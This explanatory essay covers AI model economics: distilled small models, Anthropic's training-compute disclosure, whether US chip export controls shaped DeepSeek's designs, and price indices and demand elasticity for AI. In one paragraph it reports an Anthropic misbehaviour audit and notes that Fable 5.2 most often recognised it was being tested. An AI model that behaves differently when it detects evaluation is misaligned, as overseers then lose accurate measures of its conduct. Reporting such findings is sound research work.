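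Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that below some size a model is probably too small to be a good general-purpose agent, however well it is distilled from a larger one. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on standard tests, so their scores may exaggerate how much a developer can shrink a model.

By 2026 the large developers offered models at several sizes. In *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026), the software engineer Calvin French-Owen describes asking OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna to research his interests and build him a daily news page. This cost about 10 cents, compared with about a dollar with a mid-priced model of the previous generation. At a dollar a day, a subscription would have had to cost at least $30 a month. French-Owen still used the most expensive models for nearly all his programming,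 so for him the small model added a new use rather than replacing the large ones.

Meta added the low-cost Muse Ember to its range in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 36 points on its index of general ability, compared with 44 for Meta's larger Muse Wonder, but Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task. Customers who need the extra ability have to pay for the larger model, so Meta has reason to build both.

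In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. When chips are scarce, a provider can serve more customers with the same chips by moving routine requests to a small model.

### The training runs of 2026

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Anthropic made a partial exception on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures since 2023. Kaplan had led the 2020 scaling study with Sam McCandlish before they both co-founded Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong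 discussion *backslashN's Shortform*.

By the Chinchilla rule, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a dense model with about 910 billion parameters. The run would cost about $220 million at the utilisation and rent assumed earlier for a run of 10²⁵ operations. That is about 2.5% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year, so the price of a single run can't explain why most of these models stayed below 10²⁶. Other uses of compute are a likelier explanation. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan describes compute as perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, the production of artificial training text and reinforcement learning all need it. He also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, since better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs.

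Anthropic's disclosure is not a reliable guide to other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he has no access to their data. Anthropic also made the disclosure while arguing that laws should regulate models from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, and examples of small but capable models support that argument.

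"Most" also allows for exceptions among the largest models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's two largest lines, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and he considered 3 × 10²⁶ possible for Fable 5. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 800 billion active. If so, and if it was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, pre-training alone would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Both are outsiders' guesses, but they are compatible with each other and with Anthropic's figures.

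Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. The extra compute could have gone into a larger training run, more experiments or both, so this is evidence that more compute still improves capability, but not necessarily that the model is larger.

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If developers used all of that growth for training runs of the same length, the optimal size of a dense model under the Chinchilla rule would grow about 1.8-fold each year. Transformer reported that Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027.

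Developers may also want large models for reasons other than test scores. Anthropic ran the same automated audit of misbehaviour on four Claude models of different sizes, and the larger ones did better. Scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. He also argues that a limit on pre-training alone would lead developers to combine small, cheap models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has limited size for reasons unrelated to training or serving costs, postponing pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

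## Did the chip shortage in China cause its efficient designs?

American developers choose how to divide their compute between training, experiments and customers. Chinese developers do too, but since 2022 US export controls have also limited which chips they can buy. These controls are the closest thing to an experiment on scarcity, because the US government cut China's supply for national security reasons, not because Chinese developers wanted fewer chips, and it did not cut American developers' supply. If scarcity leads to efficient designs, Chinese models should have become more efficient than American ones after the controls began, and their designers should have saved whatever the controls made scarce.

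### What the controls took away

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. The 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on the H100, then its best chip, and sold that version in China as the H800.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800's links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Half of that is available in each direction, so sending a gigabyte from one chip to the next takes 5 milliseconds instead of 2.2. The H800 is also slower at arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, but language models hardly use those, so for training only the slower links mattered.

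The 2023 rules stopped sales of the H800 as well, so DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to China. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls cannot detect chips that reach China through other countries, or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the discrepancy consistent with smuggling but not proof of it.

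DeepSeek may have had more chips than its papers suggest. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H100 and H800, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The company had acknowledged only 10,000 older chips.

### The training bill for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek reported the chip time for V3 in three parts and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 per H800 per hour:

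| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The company used 2,048 chips, so pre-training took 2,664,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

The dollar cost depends on the hourly rent as well as the measured number of hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts the cost of almost the same number of hours at $2.9 million, which implies a rent of about $1.16 an hour.

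DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and the cost of serving the model. If Patel's guess about the number of chips is right, renting all of DeepSeek's chips for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $876 million, or 157 times the reported figure. The $5.576 million is fairly compared with the cost of another company's final training run, not with its whole budget.

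### Design choices that DeepSeek tied to its chips

The slower links most clearly affected how DeepSeek divided the work. Developers often split each layer's calculation among several chips in a server, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided splitting layers this way during training because the H800's links made it inefficient. Instead, they assigned different layers and different experts to different chips.

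Tokens then had to travel between servers to reach their experts, which took about as long as the arithmetic, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the training time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip calculates for one group of tokens while it sends data for another. But up to 20 of the H800's processing units have to handle the traffic instead of training the model.

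DeepSeek also changed the model itself. In each layer, V3's router picks eight of 256 experts for each token. DeepSeek divided the experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on one server of eight chips, and limited each token to experts from at most four groups. A token sent to several experts on the same server crosses the slow network between servers once, and faster links inside the server carry it to each expert. If the router picked experts at random, each token would go to an average of 5.3 servers, so the limit cuts traffic between servers by about a quarter.

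Zhao and colleagues present this rule as a response to the H800, but it depends on the links inside each server, which the controls slowed. Data moves four times as fast inside an H800 server as between servers (200 gigabytes a second compared with 50). With H100s it would move nine times as fast, so the rule would have been at least as useful to an American developer.

The controls probably mattered more for the number of chips than for their speed. DeepSeek designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". The design also saves money in an ordinary way, by using two layers of switches instead of three. They estimate that this lowers the cost from about $7,500 per chip to about $4,400.

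### Training with 8-bit numbers

According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first open large model trained mostly with 8-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit. Numbers in 8 bits take half the memory and half as long to send over the network, and in theory a chip can multiply them twice as fast.

Eight bits can represent only a limited range of values with little precision. Engineers therefore multiply a block of numbers by a scaling factor so that the largest one just fits. If one number is unusually large, this scaling pushes the others towards zero and they lose precision. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 intermediate results its own scaling factor, so an outlier can affect only the other 127. For the parameters, it used blocks of 128 × 128.

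The H800 also loses precision when it sums 8-bit products. It keeps only about 14 bits, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a test with 4,096 products per sum. DeepSeek's software therefore moves each partial sum to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also keeps a master copy of the parameters in higher precision, because training adjusts them in steps too small to record in 8 bits. In trials on two smaller models, with about a trillion tokens of training text, the models' error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave.

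Scarcity gave DeepSeek a reason to do this difficult engineering, but nothing particular to the H800 required it. Nvidia's chips had supported 8-bit training for some time, and the company's next generation of chips, Blackwell, can apply fine-grained scaling factors in hardware.

Fitting V3 to the hardware saved roughly a third of the chip time. By Zhao and colleagues' count, V3 takes about 250 billion operations per training token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ for the whole text. Over the 2.7 million chip-hours of pre-training, that works out to 39% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which I take to equal the H100's. At 25%, a typical figure, the same run would have taken about 4.2 million hours. The mixture of experts saved more, since Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B needs almost ten times as many operations per token.

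### The case that the shortage was the cause

In a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats V3 as an example of how Chinese companies adjusted by combining the chips they could legally buy with economical models and better software. According to a transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors, Liang said of American companies that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". The Low Down, which published the translation, notes that Liang has not confirmed the transcript. He was also trying to persuade investors that his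 company had an advantage over its rivals.

The strongest evidence that the chip shortage led to efficient designs is that DeepSeek stopped using the training method that depended most on fast links between chips after export controls slowed those links. Liang's statements show that he felt the shortage, but they don't connect it to a particular decision.

### The case against

The designs that saved the most operations and memory, large-scale mixture of experts and shared attention heads, came from Google, which had plenty of chips. DeepSeek improved on this work and cites it in its V3 report.

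The shortage alone was evidently not enough to produce an efficient design, since most Chinese companies did not respond to it as DeepSeek did. Liang's interviewer said that they usually copied the architecture of Meta's Llama models, and Liang said that the big companies' models cost much more to run than his. MiniMax, working under the same export controls, went back to full attention for its M2 model because cheaper designs hurt quality.

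Liang's account of the gap also suggests that DeepSeek was catching up. He estimated that the best Chinese companies needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model structures and training methods, and that using data less well doubled the requirement again. On that estimate, companies with more chips had the most efficient designs in 2024 but did not publish them.

Latent attention, DeepSeek's method of shrinking the cache, began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent months making it work. DeepSeek's report describes its purpose as efficient serving. A smaller cache makes each answer cheaper whether or not chips are scarce, and DeepSeek was building a low-price business. In May 2024 it charged one yuan per million input tokens for V2, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said this was slightly above cost. By early 2025,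 the company estimated that a day of serving R1 could bring in $562,027 at a profit margin of 545%, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That implies a daily cost of about $87,000, enough to rent about 1,800 chips at $2 an hour. Serving took nearly as many chips as training V3 had, so DeepSeek had a strong commercial reason to make it cheaper.

American companies have the same reason to make their models efficient. Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's engineers had found a way to halve the cost of running its models. Customers were complaining about large bills at the time, and OpenAI had far more chips than any Chinese company could legally buy.

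Limited money may also explain part of the efficiency that people attribute to the chip shortage. Stewart puts the combined annual revenue of six leading Chinese AI companies at about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Liang denied in 2024 that money was a limit, but according to the 2026 transcript, he told investors that DeepSeek could not afford as much expert-labelled training data as American companies. A developer with a tenth of the income would look for cheap designs even if it could buy any chip.

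The chip shortage probably explains why DeepSeek used so few chips and how it organised the training run. It explains much less about the architecture, which owes more to published research and the cost of serving the model.

### Supply and model size in 2025 and 2026

After V3, the shortage's effect on model designs became harder to judge, because both governments kept changing the supply of chips. Nvidia had made the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules, with full-speed links but only about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. In 2025 the United States required licences to export the H20 too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the United States also withdrew a broader rule that year, which sorted countries into three tiers, before its main obligations took effect.

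Washington then relaxed its policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, a stronger chip than the H800. This time Beijing limited the supply, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that the United States moved the same month to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign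 data centres.

Chinese developers have turned to Huawei's Ascend chips, at first mainly for serving models. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 of them to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chips still did not work well for training in general, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. On December 1 DeepSeek released its software for serving models on Ascend chips (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run Global Times).

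Leaked minutes of the investor meeting show that the shortage was only partial. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its newer Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and that Liang said larger rivals needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He described buying the Huawei chips mainly as support for China's chip industry.

Even if the chip shortage encouraged efficient designs, DeepSeek's models kept growing. V4-Pro took about three times as much arithmetic to train as V3. Liang told the investors that he saw no ceiling to the scaling of language models, and DeepSeek was raising money partly to expand its computing capacity (Fortune, 2026).

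### A comparison that would separate scarcity from competition

Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI can't show what effect the export controls had, because the companies also differ in income, prices and what they publish. A better test would match Chinese and American developers with similar revenue and prices, and measure how quickly the compute they needed for a fixed capability fell before and after the controls began in October 2022. If scarcity mattered, the decline should have sped up in China relative to the United States. This test would be hard to run because few Chinese companies trained large language models before the controls, and many American companies now keep their training compute secret.

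Comparing companies within China would need less data. Companies that received H200s in 2026, or rented chips abroad, faced the same domestic competition as companies that did neither. If the shortage drives efficiency, the companies with fewer chips should produce the more efficient designs.

Comparing models developed on the two restricted chips would be a sharper test, because the chips had different limits. A developer training on H800s had reason to reduce traffic between chips, while one working with H20s had reason to reduce arithmetic and could use the links freely. Ordinary competition would push both towards the designs that are cheapest to serve. Nobody has published such a comparison, which would require companies to disclose which chips they used for each model.

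DeepSeek's next model, V5, may provide another test. The company plans to train it mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. If scarcity shapes designs, V5 should rely less on whatever those chips do badly than models trained on Nvidia's chips do. But the result will be hard to interpret, because The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design its future chips.

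## Have models become cheaper, and has total spending fallen?

DeepSeek's customers benefit from its efficient designs if the company passes on the savings, whether or not a chip shortage led to those designs. For AI buyers in general, reaching a fixed level of performance costs less every year, though estimates of the yearly fall range from about 40% to 97%. Total spending on AI has risen steeply over the same years. The Jevons paradox could explain this, but spending would also have risen if models had become more useful without becoming cheaper. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how fast prices have fallen and how strongly buyers respond to lower prices.

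### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the price of fixed capabilities for Epoch AI. They used five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found the cheapest model that reached a chosen score on each test at each date. They measured the cost of answering a question, so a model that needs fewer tokens counts as cheaper even if each token costs the same.

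One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model answered 75% of its questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

That is about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Across all the tests and scores, the price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (1 ÷ 0.53⁴). Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate was 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. The full report, Roodman's (2026) *The plunging price of thought*,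 measures the trend from 2023, and coarser evidence extends it back to 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

Similar methods have given both higher and lower rates. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used listed prices per token from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to models from almost every company. They found that the price of a GPT-4-class model had fallen 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated that a task at a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

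Earlier work estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The same work tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of changing competition, and dividing out the fall in chip prices. About threefold a year remained, which leaves a factor of roughly two to three for cheaper chips and stronger competition together. It also found that running the best models had become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always buys the newest model can therefore face rising bills while every fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

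### Prices across the whole market

Few buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model at every release, so Zhu (2026) tried to measure prices across the whole market in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers.

The simplest method, a matched-model index, tracks the price of each model from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this index fell by only about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). It fell slowly because developers rarely change the price of a model they already sell. Instead they release a better model at a similar price, which the index doesn't count as a price drop because the new model has no earlier price.

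A hedonic index, which economists have long used for computers, allows for the improvement. It comes from a regression on all the models and months together:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the increase in log price for each additional unit of capability, and the month effects show how the price of a fixed capability changes over time. Suppose a January model and a July model both cost $10 per million tokens, but the July model is one unit more capable. If β is 0.8, the price at constant capability has fallen to e^(−0.8) ≈ 45% of its January level, although neither model's price has changed.

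To measure capability, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 tests. The hedonic index, which adjusts prices for capability, fell by 0.51 a year on a log scale, or about 40%. The average listed price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, so the whole fall came from improvements in the models, which were worth 0.58 a year.

The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, after developers released cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Its changes add up to +0.05, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow a fall of 17%. The data also end before the price cuts of September 2026.

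The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software for the consumer price index, and Zhu estimates that this method would miss about 86% of the fall in AI prices.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, made a similar calculation for the models on OpenRouter. Between February 2024 and October 2026, their hedonic price index fell 71% a year and their matched-model index fell 14% a year. When weighted by use, the matched-model index rose about 11% a year, because Google and DeepSeek raised the introductory prices of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, after customers had adopted them.

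### Why the estimates disagree

The table converts the main estimates to the same unit, the factor by which a price falls in a year.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model of GPT-4's class, per token | 2023–2025 | 32-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a test score, per question | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | All models at constant capability, weighted by use, per token | 2024–2026 | 3.4-fold |
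| Zhu | All models at constant capability, unweighted, per token | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average price paid per token | 2024–2026 | 1.2-fold |
| Zhu | The same models from month to month, per token | 2025–2026 | 1.07-fold |

The two highest rates come from following the cheapest model, but that choice does not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest models and found that the lowest price per token fell 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57% among those above the 75th percentile. Both rates are close to those for the whole market and far from a 13-fold fall (92%).

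Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of tokens models use per question. When a new model reaches an old score with a tenth as many tokens, its cost per question falls tenfold even if its price per token stays the same. Epoch AI's measure includes that saving, but an index of token prices does not. Zhu could not check how much this matters, because token counts were available for only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data.

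For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu found that the price of a given level of capability fell about sevenfold with all models weighted equally and about 22-fold with models weighted by token use. One year of data from one marketplace is a small sample, but it suggests that the 40% figure understates the fall for the models people use most.

Customers have mostly used the fall in the price of capability to buy more capable models, much as developers have used efficient designs to build larger ones. The average price customers paid per token was roughly flat during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens of prompt and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output, according to Demirer and colleagues. Over the same period, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index that combines eight tests.

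### Doubts about tests and subsidies

All the estimates at constant capability depend on test scores, and some scores are probably too high. A model will score higher than its ability warrants on a test if its training text included the questions. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Six of the nine tests that could be checked behaved differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different years.

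Removing the six suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the estimated yearly price fall by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.38. This is possible because a price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Removing the tests halved β, so the same improvement in capability was worth about half as much money. Across all versions, the estimated yearly fall ranged from 29% to 59%.

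Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure may have a similar weakness. Epoch AI has acknowledged that the rapid fall in costs might partly be an artefact of measuring it with tests, because distilled models tend to do better on tests than in practice.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised another objection. AI companies have been making large losses with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. This is a good reason to doubt that prices equal costs, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. If a company always charges 80% of its costs, its prices fall as fast as its costs. To turn an annual fivefold fall in costs into a 13-fold fall in prices, a company that had been breaking even would have to charge 38% of its costs after one year and 15% after two, and few investors would fund such losses for long.

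Open models provide a partial check, because any company with enough chips can serve them and the hosts do not have to recover the cost of training. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models that at least ten companies offered in late 2025. Open models cost 87% less than closed ones of similar measured ability. Competition between hosts probably keeps these prices fairly close to the cost of serving, though some hosts may be selling at a loss to win customers.

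### The price of a finished task

For most users, the price of a completed job matters more than the price of a token. Chen and colleagues compared bills and found that hidden reasoning can make a model with cheap tokens expensive to use. Zhu tried to build a price index for finished tasks by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests.

The results were inconclusive. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, but each margin of error included both a rise and a fall. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to use the same counts for all the earlier months. The index therefore cannot reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. The results leave open whether finished tasks have become cheaper across the market,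 and they do not contradict the steep falls that Roodman and Bye found for exam questions.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out that the cost of real work includes failed attempts, automatic checks and a person's approval. The reader expected this total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose a task needs 30 cents of computing and $2 of an employee's time to check the result. If computing becomes 725 times cheaper, as it did in the GPQA example, the total falls from $2.30 to just over $2.00, or by 13%. Such a customer has little reason to order more work until the model is reliable enough to need less checking.

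### How demand responds to price

Cheaper tokens raise total spending only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Researchers have estimated this elasticity several times, nearly always from OpenRouter's records, because the marketplace publishes how many tokens each model handles.

The roughest estimate comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace. It plots each model's use against its price and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Expensive models are usually better, and people use them for that reason, so this comparison does not measure the effect of a price cut. The study makes no claim about causes.

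Demirer and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality by comparing companies that serve the same open model. They used 32,539 daily observations and controlled for each company's speed, delay and maximum text length. The elasticity was 0.55 when they compared different models on the same day and 1.08 when they compared prices for the same model. It was 1.11 in their strictest version, which compared companies serving the same model on the same day and controlled for lasting differences between them, such as reputation.

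Zhang and colleagues compared models from different developers while allowing for capability, speed, maximum text length and the developer's general popularity.

| Study | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models, ignoring quality | 0.05–0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Different models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model at different prices | 1.08 |
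| Demirer and colleagues | The same model on the same day, from different hosts | 1.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, allowing for capability | 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same model before and after a price change | 0.36 |

None of these figures measures the elasticity of demand for AI as a whole. If one host cuts its price by 10% and processes 11% more tokens, many of the extra tokens come from customers who would otherwise have used another host. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be well below 1.1, and conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to occur in the short run. Their estimate of 1.1 may also reflect OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send a customer's requests to a cheaper host.

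Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 may be too low. A seller whose customers respond that weakly to price could raise its price, serve fewer tokens and earn more, so a company that sets its prices well would not keep its price that low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the estimate is biased towards zero if expensive models have advantages that the data do not capture. Such estimates also depend on the assumed size of the potential market, and changing that assumption moves a similar calculation from 0.78 to 1.10.

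If the price halves, total spending falls by 19% with an elasticity of 0.7 and rises by 7% with an elasticity of 1.1. Neither elasticity is high enough to account for the growth on OpenRouter, where weekly use rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. Even if prices fell 13-fold a year and the elasticity were 1.1, use would grow only about 17-fold a year.

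New kinds of use are a more likely explanation for the rest of the growth than OpenRouter's own popularity, because Zhang and colleagues found that its token volume had grown no faster than the total Google reports across all its products. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter can classify, and by 2026 coding agents and general-purpose agents were among its largest customers. An agent that edits software for hours uses far more tokens than a person asking questions, and a lower price would not have created this demand before models were good enough to do the work.

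Short-run estimates also leave out slow responses. Demirer and colleagues note that companies take time to decide whether and how to use language models, so a price cut may have little effect within weeks but a large one within years. The steam engines Jevons wrote about are an example, since much of the extra coal went to mines and mills that had not used steam before.

### The price war of September 2026

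In September 2026, several developers cut their prices within days of each other, which might have provided a natural test of demand. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, for Axios, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna halved the cost for its largest business customers compared with the previous versions. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on its price and performance just a day before these releases removed much of its advantage.

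Use of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the model with the very small attention cache, rose the fastest. It grew 172% in a single week, which made the model the most used on OpenRouter. At an elasticity of 1.1, it would take a price cut of about 60% to produce that rise. But the model was new, and use of a new model grows quickly from a low base whatever its price. V4.1-Flash also did better than its predecessor on many tests.

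Customers who switched to V4.1-Flash from another model did not add to total demand. Zhang and colleagues found that when a leading model loses customers, newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and price changes account for almost none of the loss. An existing model's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release.

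The trading firm Citadel Securities offers better evidence of higher total demand in a report that Mills cites. It found that falling prices per token were encouraging more use and that total spending on AI was rising. The bank Morgan Stanley also expected cheap Chinese models to increase demand for computing by attracting customers who could not afford AI before. Both conclusions fit the Jevons paradox, but total spending was already rising before September, and Citadel's report, as Mills describes it, does not separate the effect of the cuts from that trend.

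Businesses had been worrying about their bills earlier in the year. Hess reported that OpenAI's customers had complained about large bills, and Mills wrote that "AI sticker shock" already felt like a distant memory. A company's bills can rise while prices fall if it changes what it buys. It may use several times as many tokens for the same task if it replaces a single request with a team of agents, and it may pay more for each answer if it moves to the newest reasoning model.

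### What has happened to total spending

Spending on training has risen every year because developers buy more computation than falling prices alone would allow them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The compute that one dollar buys must therefore have grown by

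5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43-fold a year

This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for 22% of the growth in training compute and larger budgets for the other 78%. With constant budgets, training compute would have grown 1.43-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Spending on chips shows the same pattern at a slower pace. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Given the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar, spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year after inflation. Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest American cloud companies planned capital spending of about $325 billion in 2025, most of it on data centres and chips, and that forecasts made that year for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. The forecasts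 imply growth of at least 1.5-fold, which is consistent with the estimate for chips.

Growth is even faster at individual companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The bill for that quarter was also larger than the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

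To estimate how much of this cheaper models could have caused, the table applies the rebound formula, η^(ε−1), to three of the price trends. The formula also gives the change in total spending when a price falls η-fold. The elasticities (ε) of 0.7 and 1.1 are in the range of published estimates, and 1.5 is a guess at the long-run figure.

| Yearly fall in price | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1.1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
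|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (average price paid) | 0.95× | 1.02× | 1.1× |
| 3.4-fold (constant capability, all models) | 0.69× | 1.13× | 1.9× |
| 13-fold (constant capability, cheapest model) | 0.46× | 1.29× | 3.6× |

With an elasticity of 0.7, cheaper models would have reduced total spending, so something else must have caused all of the growth. With 1.1, spending would have risen by at most 29% a year, which is about half of the growth in chip spending on a logarithmic scale and about a fifth of the growth in training costs. With 1.5 and the fastest price trend, cheaper models could explain nearly all of the growth. The published estimates therefore suggest that efficiency caused only a minor part of the growth, but they come from short-run switching between suppliers. A long-run elasticity of 1.5 would support the critics who blame efficiency for the growth, but no study here has measured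 long-run elasticity.

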